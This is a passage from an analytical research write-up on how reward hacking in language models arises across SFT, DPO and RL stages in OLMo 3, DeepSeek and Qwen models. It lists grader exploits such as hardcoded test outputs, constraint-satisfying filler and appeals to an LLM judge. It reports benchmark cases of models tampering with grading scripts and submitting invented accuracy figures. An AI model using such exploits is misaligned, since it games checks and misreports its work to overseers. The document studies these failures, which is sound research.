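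Coding skill barely changed between the two versions. The score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, went from 83.5 to 83.3, and scores on two simpler coding benchmarks rose by 0.3 points or less. If the later model exploited coding graders much more often, better general programming would be a weak explanation. The researcher would still need to test separately whether the model notices exploits and whether it is willing to use them, since 1,550 more training steps could have changed either.

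The comparison cannot show when an exploit first appeared, because both models had already been through SFT, DPO and hundreds of steps of RL. It also covers only one run, chosen because it performed best. The developers stopped at 2,300 steps for lack of compute while scores were still improving, so a behaviour that had not appeared by then might have appeared later.

The other natural comparison is between RL-Zero and Think at 7B. Both start from the same base model, but only Think goes through SFT and DPO. If a hack appears in both, it cannot depend on the SFT examples or preference pairs. If it appears only in Think, it could come from SFT, from DPO, or from RL acting on what the model learned in those stages.

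Several other differences between RL-Zero and Think complicate the result. RL-Zero allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens during training and Think up to 32,000. RL-Zero used short, plain prompts because these worked much better on a model that had never seen the chat format. Its maths problems came from a separate set of 13,300, which the developers built by removing duplicates, non-English questions and text that overlapped with pretraining or test data, and keeping one question from each group of similar ones. Their difficulty filter then removed only problems that the base model solved in all eight attempts. The RL-Zero model trained on a mix of domains is the closest match to Think, which also trained on a mix. Ettinger and colleagues found that it improved less in each domain than versions trained on a single domain, so it may also have had less practice against each grader.

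RL-Zero shows that the effects of RL depend on midtraining. The developers ran the same RL on two early base models with different midtraining data. The model whose data had too few reasoning examples did not learn to write longer responses, go back over its mistakes or check its answers. The results differed because RL built on different existing behaviors in each model, and reward exploits could depend on midtraining in the same way.

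The developers also ran RL on random rewards, giving each answer a 1 or a 0 regardless of quality, to check that the base model had not memorised the test questions. Benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. Random rewards could also serve as a control in exploit research, because behaviour that increases under the real grader but not under random rewards probably depends on what the real grader rewards.

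The developers came close to a two-by-two design for DPO and RL. They ran 1,000 steps of RL on the 7B model twice, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint. The average benchmark score rose from 70.1 to 71.9 in the first run and from 72.7 to 74.1 in the second. RL therefore added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 points with it, a small difference for single runs. These scores don't show how the two stages interact on exploit rates, but measuring exploit rates on the same four models would. The standard Think sequence includes three of these models but not the one trained with RL directly from SFT.

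### What the RL graders reward

The OLMo 3 Think models trained on about 105,000 prompts in four domains. The table shows what earned reward in each domain and how a model might earn it without doing the task. These possible exploits follow from how the graders work and are not evidence that OLMo 3 learned to use them.

| Domain | Prompts | What earns reward | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
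| Maths | 30,186 | A final answer that matches the reference: 1 or 0 | Guess or recall the answer and write faulty reasoning around it |
| Code | 23,110 | The share of tests passed, or 1 only if all pass | Hardcode expected outputs, or handle only the cases that the tests cover |
| Instruction following | 30,186 | Meeting every checkable constraint in the prompt: 1 or 0 | Satisfy the constraints with empty or irrelevant text |
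| General chat | 21,387 | A score from 0 to 1 from a language model, with or without a reference answer | Write in a style the judge favours, or address the judge directly |

The maths grader is the hardest to exploit in a way that matters to a user, because the final answer must be right. It uses SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, to match equivalent forms of an answer. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct derivation.

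For code, the origin of the tests matters as much as the scoring rule. For just over half of the coding prompts, language models rewrote the problem, produced a solution and wrote tests. The developers kept an example if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests, and they removed the tests it failed. Every remaining test therefore agrees with the generated solution. If that solution crashes on an empty list, the test that would have caught the crash is gone, and a later model can ignore empty lists without losing reward. If the solution and a test share a misunderstanding, the test penalizes correct programs and rewards those that copy the mistake.

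When the reward is the share of tests passed, partial exploits are rewarded. A program that hardcodes three of ten expected outputs scores 0.3, while an honest attempt that fails every test scores 0. Under the all-or-nothing rule, both would score 0. The developers tried both rules, so anyone repeating the RL stage needs the settings of the particular run as well as the grader's code.

Instruction prompts include up to five constraints, such as a word limit or a required phrase. The grader checks only these constraints, so if a prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis in exactly three paragraphs without commas, three comma-free paragraphs on any topic would pass.

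Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode turned off, scores OLMo 3's chat answers during RL. The same model, with reasoning on, generated the preferred responses in the Think model's DPO data, so DPO moves OLMo 3 towards Qwen3's way of answering. If Qwen3 gives higher scores to its own style, a stage comparison could show that style growing in both stages even though neither was designed to reward it. A second judge from an unrelated family would help to separate better answers from more Qwen-like ones.

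### The developers' own evidence of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means continuing to push a score up after it has stopped tracking what the developer wants. It overlaps with reward hacking, but benchmark scores can show it without revealing any individual hack. The OLMo 3 team saw it when they ran RL on instruction following alone. The 7B model's score rose on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, while it fell on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the quality of chat responses. When the team trained on all four domains together, the model's IFEval score rose about as much and its AlpacaEval score stayed high.

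Mixed training also produced lower reward in each domain than training on that domain alone, while performance on separate benchmarks stayed stable or improved. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that mixing may prevent some reward hacking. The results fit that explanation, but a model training on four domains also gets less practice in each one per step, which would lower its training reward with or without hacks. The stable AlpacaEval score is not fully independent evidence, because the mix includes a reward from a chat judge, which resembles AlpacaEval's own method. Counting hacks in the rollouts from mixed and single-domain training would test this more directly.

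The longer run that produced OLMo 3.1 shows a similar trade-off even with mixed data. These are the scores for the 32B Think model:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 RL steps | After 2,300 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (less familiar instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
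| AlpacaEval (judged chat quality) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

By the end, RL had cancelled the entire AlpacaEval gain from DPO. Each drop during RL was much larger than the 1.2 points by which scores typically varied when the developers repeated the evaluation. Most of the other scores rose or held steady, so the model had not simply become worse. The large gain on IFBench suggests a real improvement in following constraints, although the training prompts drew on that benchmark's training set. The AlpacaEval score reflects a judge's ratings of chat responses, and that judge has biases too.

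The other models do not all follow this pattern. During RL, AlpacaEval scores fell from 69.7 to 59.8 for the 32B Instruct model and slightly for the 7B Instruct model, but rose from 50.6 to 52.1 for the 7B Think model. These results justify a closer look at the chat and instruction rollouts of the 32B models, but they don't show that RL taught those models to hack.

The developers report that dropping the KL penalty did not cause over-optimisation, but their result for instruction following alone makes this hard to accept as a general rule. The variety of graders may be largely why the model stayed near its earlier behaviour without the penalty. Training on one domain and on the mix of domains, each with and without the penalty, would test this.

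Performance on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles improved with training on up to about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, then levelled off or declined. The preferred responses were often much longer than the rejected ones, by more than 500 tokens in a fifth of the unfiltered pairs. As a result, models learned to write at length, though nobody intended to teach them this. For Instruct, the developers limited the gap to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs.

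### Whose habits did OLMo 3 learn?

Much of OLMo 3's post-training text comes from other companies' models. For the Think model's SFT data, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, generated most of the responses in maths, code and instruction following, and DeepSeek R1 generated those for chat and safety. Both models were trained with RL, so OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint has already been trained on responses from RL-trained models before its own RL begins.

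The coding examples deserve the closest inspection. For one set of Python problems, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 responses per prompt, and the developers kept those that passed tests generated by GPT-4.1. These responses make up about 467,000 of the 2.25 million SFT examples for the 32B model. If QwQ-32B sometimes wrote programs that passed the tests without solving the problem, this filter would have kept them. Because the examples are public, a researcher can run them against stricter tests and count the hacks.

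In the Think model's DPO data, Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. DPO trains the model on the contrast between them. A 7B SFT checkpoint's average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5 when the developers trained it to imitate the preferred responses, but rose to 72.9 when they used the same responses in DPO pairs. DPO should therefore do little to reinforce a shortcut that both Qwen models use equally often, but it could strongly reinforce one that only the larger model can carry out. Researchers can check for this by comparing the exploit rates of the preferred and rejected responses. About 23,000 of the 200,000 prompts concern code, few enough to check in full.

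The Instruct models add several teachers from OpenAI. Responses from GPT-4.1 replaced older ones in the SFT data, and GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 produced examples of tool use. Instruct's DPO data combines pairs from the two Qwen models with pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, plus some conversations in which GPT-4o wrote the better final reply and GPT-3.5 the worse one. With so many teachers, a habit found only in Instruct would be difficult to trace to one of them from behaviour alone, but researchers can search the published examples for it.

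### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

Tülu 3 introduced the sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR that OLMo 3 later extended. Lambert and colleagues applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released the post-training data, code and a checkpoint for each stage. Meta has not released the pretraining data. Researchers can therefore compare Tülu 3's post-training stages in detail, but they cannot check whether an exploit already appeared in the base model's training text.

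Tülu 3's RLVR stage rewarded only maths answers and checkable instructions, so it offers no direct evidence on whether RL teaches a model to hardcode tests, but it is well suited to studying the instruction grader. Lambert and colleagues reported over-optimisation when they weakened the KL penalty. The model drifted further from its starting point, and larger drift usually came with lower average scores across their benchmarks. Tülu 3 kept the penalty and OLMo 3 dropped it, but comparing them would not isolate the penalty's effect because they also differ in base model, algorithm and data.

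OLMo 2's base model and post-training are both fully open. The 7B version has four public checkpoints: base, SFT, DPO and the final Instruct model after RLVR. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared all four, but they caution that such comparisons do not isolate the effect of any one training method. The 1B, 7B and 13B models also have public pretraining checkpoints. OLMo 2's RL did not include the code and general chat rewards that OLMo 3 added.

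OLMo 2 has an advantage for research on the origins of reward hacking, because its base model is probably less influenced by models trained with RL. Its midtraining concentrated on maths, and the deliberate use of reasoning traces came with OLMo 3. But OLMo 2 is worse at coding, with its 32B base model scoring 20.5 on the developers' coding benchmarks, compared with 39.7 for OLMo 3. Weaker coding ability will make some attempted exploits fail, so it is more important to measure attempts as well as successes.

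OLMo 3's midtraining mix contains 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3's SFT data, including examples that the Tülu team filtered out of its own final set. If both models show the same unusual behavior, this shared data is a possible cause. Anyone tracing a behavior to the Tülu data would also need to search the unfiltered version.

### Instella-MoE and other open families

Instella-MoE, from the chip maker AMD, is a newer release with a similar sequence of stages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion weights. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists six checkpoints, taken after pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, SFT, DPO and RL. AMD also releases the training code, settings and data mixtures.

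The last of the six checkpoints went through RL on instruction following and then on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own responses and learns from the feedback of several teacher models. There is no released checkpoint between these two stages, so a change after DPO could come from the instruction grader or from the teachers. This is unfortunate, because the OLMo 3 team found over-optimisation when training on instruction following alone. The midtrained checkpoint merges models trained on different data mixtures, so it does not correspond to one dataset.

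Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it can send the same token to different parts of the network at different training stages. Liu and colleagues turned off two load-balancing mechanisms during DPO to limit this. A researcher looking for the cause of a hack inside the model should check the routing at each checkpoint as well as the weights.

The remaining families are more useful for studying base training than RL. Ettinger and colleagues scored several base-training checkpoints from each of Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2. For K2-V2, they used a pretraining checkpoint that the developers uploaded in January 2026 to replace an earlier one. Researchers should therefore record the exact version and download date of every checkpoint, because a name alone may not identify the weights. SmolLM3, a 3B model from Hugging Face, went through SFT and preference training but not RL. Researchers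 could use it to test whether hacks appear without RL, at least at a small scale.

Marco-MoE, another 2026 release, is a fully open multilingual model. Its developers converted an existing dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) into a mixture of experts. Researchers studying where its behaviour began would also need the earlier model's training history.

The table compares the main families against the release checklist. A dash means the technical reports for OLMo 3 and Instella-MoE do not document the item for that family, though the developer may still have released it.

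| Family | Stage endpoints | Steps within stages | Data | Graders | Rollouts | Repeat seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | All stages, some as merged models | All of base training; some of RL-Zero-Code; one DPO checkpoint for 32B Think | All stages | Code and judge prompts | None listed | Two midtraining runs at 32B |
| OLMo 2 | Base, SFT, DPO and RLVR | Pretraining | All stages | Code | — | Three midtraining runs at 7B and four at 32B, not all the same length |
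| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO and RLVR, on Meta's base models | — | Post-training only | Code | — | — |
| Instella-MoE | Six, with RL and distillation combined in the last | — | Mixtures for each stage | Training code and settings | — | — |
| Marin | Three base phases at 8B and two at 32B | — | Base training | — | — | — |
| Apertus | Three late base phases at 8B and 70B; final Instruct models | — | Base training | — | — | — |
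| K2-V2 | Five base stages at 70B; final Instruct model | — | Base training | — | — | — |
| SmolLM3 | Base and final models | — | Base training | No RL stage | No RL stage | — |

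## What can DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1 show?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published much less of its training record than the Allen Institute has, but it has released an RL-Zero model nearly a hundred times the size of OLMo's. Its V3, R1-Zero and R1 models each have 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. V3 dates to December 2024 and the other two to January 2025 (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek*). A later benchmark measured an exploit rate of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. Interpreting that gap requires knowing which training steps separate the two models.

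### How the models are related

DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1 all descend from V3-Base, which DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Nature*, describes how the company made all three models and three intermediate versions of R1 (Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3).

| Model | Starting weights | Training | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | None | Pretraining | Released |
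| V3 | V3-Base | SFT, then RL | Released |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | 10,400 steps of RL | Released |
| R1 Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on a few thousand reasoning examples | Described only |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 | RL on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | Described only |
| R1 Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 examples | Described only |
| R1 | Dev3 | 1,700 steps of RL, with learned reward models in the last 400 | Released |

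DeepSeek went back to V3-Base for the second round of SFT, so Dev3 inherited only training text from Dev1 and Dev2, not weights. The developers sampled several responses per prompt from the model after its first RL stage and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 non-reasoning examples, some of them from V3's SFT data. Similarly, they filtered R1-Zero's solutions for correct answers, had V3 tidy them up, and used the results to train Dev1.

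A hack that passed these filters could have reached R1 by the same route. R1 could then have learned it by imitation, even though R1's weights were never trained in the RL run that produced the hack.

Outsiders would need the 800,000 examples to check them for hacks. Guo and colleagues write that they are releasing the SFT and RL data, but their revised paper has a placeholder where the address should be. DeepSeek also used these examples to distil R1 into six smaller Qwen and Llama models, which may carry an indirect trace of any hacks in the data.

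### What each pair of models isolates

V3-Base and R1-Zero are the cleanest pair to compare, because only RL separates them. At each step, R1-Zero produced 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million rollouts over the run. An exploit that occurred at a constant rate of one in a million rollouts would turn up about five times. A KL penalty kept R1-Zero close to a reference model, but Guo and colleagues replaced that reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model could change, but not how far it could eventually drift from V3-Base.

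Even this pair can't show that a hack originated in RL, because V3-Base could have picked it up from its training data. That data came from web pages and e-books, and the developers found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They worried that R1-Zero might have learned to reason from such text rather than from RL, so they ran about 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. Researchers could use a similar control for reward hacking by running RL on a base model that is older than most public discussion of the exploit.

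Comparing the two endpoints also can't show when during training a change happened. DeepSeek had the rollouts, so it could see that the word "wait" was almost absent from R1-Zero's reasoning early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000.

The remaining pairs each mix several causes:

- V3-Base and V3 differ by SFT and RL together.
- R1-Zero and R1 differ by two rounds of SFT, two rounds of RL and a return to the base model in between.
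- V3 and R1-Zero sit on separate branches, and neither is an earlier version of the other. A higher exploit rate in R1-Zero could mean that its training raised the rate, that V3's training lowered it, or both.

The Dev checkpoints would have let researchers study each step of R1's training separately. Guo and colleagues ran ordinary benchmarks on them but report no exploit rates for any version. The steps had different effects on the benchmark scores. On Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, Dev1 scored 6.7, Dev2 25.6, Dev3 44.8 and R1 53.3.

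### Why DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because, in their experience, models learn to hack them during large-scale RL, and retraining the reward model takes extra compute. They also tried a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, and list reward hacking among their reasons for abandoning it.

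R1 needed some learned rewards because helpfulness in tasks like essay writing can't be scored by a rule. The developers trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses that V3 had judged. To reduce known biases, they had V3 judge each pair four times with the order shuffled, and kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall. Even so, when they trained against this model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. They concluded that longer training on such rewards makes reward hacking more likely, and used them only in the last 400 steps.

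R1's published scores don't show the same pattern. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 at Dev3 to 2,029 after the final RL stage. The gains on judged chat benchmarks were larger but are harder to interpret. R1's ArenaHard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3, but V3 had judged the reward model's training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect similarity between V3's judgments and those of ArenaHard's judge rather than better answers.

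All of this evidence concerns learned reward models. DeepSeek regards rule-based graders as robust, and Guo and colleagues give no count of hardcoded programs or other hacks against them. But their description of the RL data suggests some ways to earn reward without solving the task. The 22,000 science questions are multiple choice with four to eight options, so a blind guess earns the accuracy reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time. The 17,000 algorithm problems have hidden tests, which make hardcoding difficult. Another 8,000 tasks involve fixing a bug, and each comes with unit tests that the buggy code fails. If the model could read those tests, it could write code that passed them without fixing the bug.

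R1-Zero may not have trained on exactly this set. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps cover about 333,000 questions, which the developers describe as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, more than twice the number of reasoning prompts they list.

### A benchmark for models that use tools

Kunvar Thaman, an independent researcher, built *Reward Hacking Benchmark* around four families of tasks with six steps each:

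- Data pipeline: clean a set of event logs, train a small model on them and test it.
- Log forensics: trace a fault through service logs and write a script that fixes it.
- Performance optimisation: make a program faster without breaking it.
- Multi-file reconstruction: rebuild a dataset from scattered pieces.

Models attempt the steps singly or in chains, where each step needs files from the one before.

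The prompt tells the model to complete the task and doesn't mention cheating or monitoring. The model can access grading scripts and some metadata, as in many public benchmarks. Thaman reports planting no exploits, although the standard setup includes decoy files. A grader outside the model's workspace recomputes the correct answer, and a separate rule-based detector searches the logs for six kinds of exploit.

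| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Copy the answers from a metadata file |
| Tampering | Edit the benchmark script so that it runs fewer iterations |
| Sequence manipulation | Skip a training step and invent its results |
| Proxy gaming | Submit one vague entry that satisfies the format check |
| Special-casing | Look up the file names that appear in the visible tests |
| Denial of evaluation | Make the program time out so that the run does not count |

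The examples come from an appendix that describes its reasoning traces as synthetic reconstructions of recurring patterns, although the main text calls them verbatim. They illustrate the categories but are weak evidence of what any model wrote. The main text describes one R1-Zero run in some detail. The model read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted made-up accuracy figures with an empty model file.

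Thaman scores correctness and exploits separately, so his exploit rate includes more than successful hacks. A run that copies the right answer from a metadata file counts as both correct and an exploit, and a failed attempt to disrupt the grader also counts as an exploit.

### V3 and R1-Zero on the benchmark

R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate of the 13 models, and V3 had one of the lowest.

| | V3 | R1-Zero |
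|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log forensics | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Performance optimisation | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Multi-file reconstruction | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Overall (95% interval) | 0.6% (0.1–2.6%) | 13.9% (10.0–18.5%) |
| Harder versions of the tasks | 3.9% | 22.3% |
| Task success | 77.8% | 81.2% |

The overall gap is 13.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.9 to 17.4. V3's exploits were mostly leakage, while R1-Zero's were mostly sequence manipulation and tampering.

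The harder versions of the tasks have more data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, but the same exploits are available. V3's exploit rate was more than six times as high on them as on the standard tasks, and R1-Zero's was 1.6 times as high, though R1-Zero's rose more in percentage points. V3's rate on the standard tasks may therefore be low partly because those tasks were easy. Across all the models, a successful honest solution took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones.

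Exploits also became more common in longer chains, with a jump at five steps. Thaman points out that the fifth step in each family is the first one graded against data the model can't see, so the model can no longer check its own work and may be more likely to fake it. This explanation is plausible, but each model attempted only five chains of each length, so a single exploit changes a model's rate by 20 percentage points. The chain results can support a pattern across all the models but not a comparison between V3 and R1-Zero.

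### The sample sizes do not fit the rates

Each model attempted 10 instances of every family, with six steps per instance. That makes 60 observations per family and 240 across all families, and 35 chains bring the total to 275. The overall intervals fit this total well. V3's interval matches two exploits in 275 observations, and R1-Zero's matches 38 exploits.

The rates for each family don't fit the number of observations. One exploit in 60 observations is 1.7%, but V3's four family rates are all between 0.4% and 0.8%. Even if all 35 chains belonged to a single family, the smallest rate above zero for that family would be about 1.1%. If all four families have rates above zero, there must also have been at least four exploits, twice as many as the overall interval implies. Four exploits would round to 0.6% only if there were more than 600 observations of V3. R1-Zero's family rates don't correspond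 to whole numbers of exploits out of 60 either.

The overall rates equal the plain averages of the four family rates, so Thaman may have weighted or adjusted the family counts in a way he doesn't explain. He has promised to release the logs and analysis scripts, which should show whether he did. Until then, the family rates shouldn't count as four separate confirmations of the gap.

Thaman also tested a hardened setup that hides the metadata, randomises file names, verifies each step and protects the grader. He reports that hardening cut the average exploit rate across all models from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed task success. But the 13 standard exploit rates average only 4.6%, so the 6.5% presumably includes other runs, perhaps on the harder tasks.

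The overall gap probably holds despite these problems. If the totals of 2 and 38 are right, chance is very unlikely to explain it, and the two intervals are far apart, with the lower one ending at 2.6% and the higher one starting at 10.0%. But the observations are less independent than the calculation assumes. Ten instances of one step present the same opportunity for an exploit ten times, so a single repeated behavior could account for many of R1-Zero's 38 exploits.

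### What else could explain the gap?

Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in more than RL. He considers the gap strong evidence that post-training dominated by RL is associated with more reward hacking, but he doesn't claim to have isolated RL as the cause. He also found gaps in the same direction between pairs of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are weaker evidence because the developers have not published comparable training details. Anthropic's lower-scoring model is also the newer one, so better training against hacking could explain the difference.

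His label for V3, "SFT-focused", understates its RL training. Guo and colleagues state that V3 went through RL as well as SFT, and they built R1's reward models on V3's pipeline, with similar preference pairs. The benchmark therefore compares two models that both had RL. V3 had it after SFT, probably with a good deal of reward for pleasing a judge, while R1-Zero had RL alone, with rewards for correct answers.

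It is also unclear which V3 Thaman tested, because DeepSeek released an updated version, V3-0324, in March 2025. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a secondhand source, reports that DeepSeek used R1 for the reasoning part of that version's fine-tuning. If Thaman tested V3-0324, the model had learned partly from an RL-trained one, and its low rate of exploiting graders would suggest that distillation doesn't always pass on that tendency.

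Poor instruction following could account for some of R1-Zero's exploits. On IFEval, V3-Base scored 58.6, R1-Zero 46.6 and V3 86.1, so R1-Zero followed instructions less well than its base model. The reward-hacking benchmark's rules can flag a run for sequence manipulation if it produces a later file without the earlier ones it depends on, and for tampering if it writes anything in the task folder. A model that follows instructions poorly could do either by accident.

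Thaman's manual check is somewhat reassuring, since the three mistakes it found were all cases of leakage. But if he drew his 50 flagged runs at random from those of all 13 models, only about 12 would have come from R1-Zero, too few to rule out a moderate share of accidents. Auditing all 38 of R1-Zero's flagged runs would take little work.

R1-Zero completed more of the benchmark than V3, which is a little surprising because it scored only 12.2 on Aider-Polyglot and V3 scored 49.6. The result is possible, since the two were almost level on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs. However, Thaman describes one prompt and one tool loop for all the models. R1-Zero learned to answer in a particular plain-text template, so its behaviour outside that template may not be typical.

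If RL did cause the gap, the effect must have generalised far beyond the training tasks. R1-Zero was trained with RL on maths, code, science and logic questions with checkable answers. Guo and colleagues report that even R1 couldn't use tools well, so R1-Zero had probably never earned a reward for reading a metadata file or editing a benchmark script. It might have acquired a broader tendency to look for whatever satisfies the checker, or simply the ability to find shortcuts when it reasons at length. The exploit rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. That would require a test that separately measures whether the model notices a shortcut, uses it and succeeds.

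### Which further runs would help?

Testing V3-Base, from which both V3 and R1-Zero were trained, would help most, because it would show which model's training changed the exploit rate. If V3-Base's rate were close to V3's, R1-Zero's RL would be the likely cause of the gap. If it were close to R1-Zero's, V3's post-training probably suppressed a tendency already present in V3-Base. A rate in between would mean that both models' training had changed it.

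V3-Base may be unable to operate the tools, so it would need the help base models usually get, such as a plain-text prompt with worked examples. Researchers should try those examples on R1-Zero first, because DeepSeek found that examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse.

R1 is the other obvious addition. A rate near 14% would suggest that the tendency can appear even after a restart from V3-Base, training on 800,000 SFT examples and RL with human-preference rewards, either because the SFT examples carried it over or RL created it again. A low rate would show that something in that sequence prevents or removes it, but not which step. Thaman cites a report by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, that R1 did something like specification gaming when playing chess with access to tools. That report doesn't show whether R1 exploits graders more or less often than R1-Zero.

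A modest research budget could cover these runs. Thaman puts the cost of an episode at $5 to $50, so 275 episodes would cost roughly $1,400 to $14,000 per model. With that sample, a study would distinguish a rate of 5% from R1-Zero's 13.9% more than 80% of the time. Small differences between low rates would need a larger sample, such as about 1,000 observations per model to distinguish 2% from V3's 0.6%. A group that prefers to host the models itself can follow DeepSeek's example, which runs R1 on 16 H800 GPUs.

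Repeating the RL would cost far more, but a well-funded group could afford it. Guo and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's training took 101,000 GPU hours, or about $202,000 at rental prices. The group could start again from V3-Base with a new seed, save intermediate checkpoints and keep every rollout. It would have to supply its own questions and graders because it wouldn't have DeepSeek's, and any hacks it found would depend on the flaws in its own graders.

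## What can Qwen and other weights-only releases show?

Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, comes in far more sizes than DeepSeek's models, and many are small enough for a university group to train. For most sizes, the Qwen team publishes a base model and a finished one, but not the training data or the checkpoints in between. How much comparing the two can show about RL depends on how the team trained the finished model. In the Qwen3 generation, six of the eight finished models learned from a larger model instead of through RL, and at least one of the other two has no public base model.

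### Which versions are available

Qwen released base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 in sizes from 0.5B to 72B. It also released reasoning models built from the 32B size. According to their model cards (the descriptions published with the weights), the experimental *QwQ-32B-Preview* started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the later *QwQ-32B* started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model.

Qwen3 followed in April 2025. Each finished model can either reason at length or answer directly, so most sizes have no separate instruct and reasoning versions. Qwen announced that the finished models were available with their base models, giving the 30B-A3B (30 billion parameters, 3 billion active per token) as an example. But Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen3 32B has no released base. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) includes benchmark scores for that base, so Qwen did train it.

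| Finished model | Public base | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 0.5B to 72B | Yes | Instruction tuning |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Yes, but the model started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Further training for reasoning |
| QwQ-32B | Yes, Qwen2.5-32B | SFT and RL |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B | Yes, according to the announcement | Distillation |
| Qwen3 32B | No | Two stages of SFT and two of RL |
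| Qwen3 235B-A22B | Not confirmed; the announcement does not name one | Two stages of SFT and two of RL |

Qwen has since updated Qwen3, and its code repository now calls the April 2025 models Qwen3-2504. A study should give the exact version it tested, because an update may have had different post-training.

### Most Qwen3 models learned from a teacher

Only the 32B and 235B-A22B models went through the full sequence in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*:

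1. SFT on long reasoning traces written by QwQ-32B.
2. RL with GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. SFT on a mix of long reasoning and direct answers.
4. RL on more than 20 kinds of task, including tool use.

The developers filtered the QwQ-32B traces for more than correctness, removing wrong answers, obvious guesses and responses whose summary contradicted the reasoning. This would catch some shortcuts, but a tidy program that hardcodes the expected outputs could still pass.

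For the first round of RL, Qwen's developers chose the hardest problems that were still learnable. Honest successes are rare on such problems, so GRPO would strongly reinforce a successful hack. Over 170 training steps, the 235B-A22B model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1. Its rate of reward hacking could have changed just as quickly, but the announcement includes no checkpoints from before or after this stage.

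The third stage could then have preserved any hacks. Its reasoning examples are the model's own responses, sampled after the first round of RL and filtered for quality. Any hack that passed the filter would have become an SFT example, as could also have happened when DeepSeek trained R1.

The Qwen team distilled the six smaller models in two steps, using about a tenth of the GPU hours of the full training sequence. The models first trained on responses from larger models. They then generated their own responses, and training moved their token probabilities towards those of a teacher, either Qwen3 32B or Qwen3 235B-A22B. This second step uses no reward, so a hack becomes more likely only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does.

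Comparing Qwen3-8B with its base therefore measures what the model learned from its teachers, not the effect of RL on the 8B model. If Qwen3-8B exploits graders more often than its base, the behavior may have started during RL on a teacher. Researchers could test this by also examining Qwen3-32B. A distinctive exploit found in the 32B and the finished 8B, but not in the 8B base, would suggest that distillation passed it on. The evidence would be indirect, because the Qwen3 report doesn't specify which teacher trained which student.

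The Qwen3 base models also learned from earlier finished models. Qwen2.5 models, including versions specialised for maths and code, generated trillions of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's pretraining set. This text includes instructions, questions with answers, and code. If it contains shortcuts, the base models would already have learned them, and outsiders can't search the text to check.

Qwen's developers say that well-designed rule-based rewards can prevent reward hacking. Testing that claim for Qwen3 would require the graders and rollouts as well as the weights.

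### Several reasoning models from one base

Qwen2.5-32B offers better evidence about RL because several developers trained reasoning models from it in different ways, creating a natural experiment. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by fine-tuning the base model on R1's responses, without any RL on the new model. Qwen used SFT and RL to make QwQ-32B. The Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO projects ran RL directly on the base model.

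| Model to compare with the base | What training added | What a higher exploit rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on R1's responses | Imitation alone can raise the rate |
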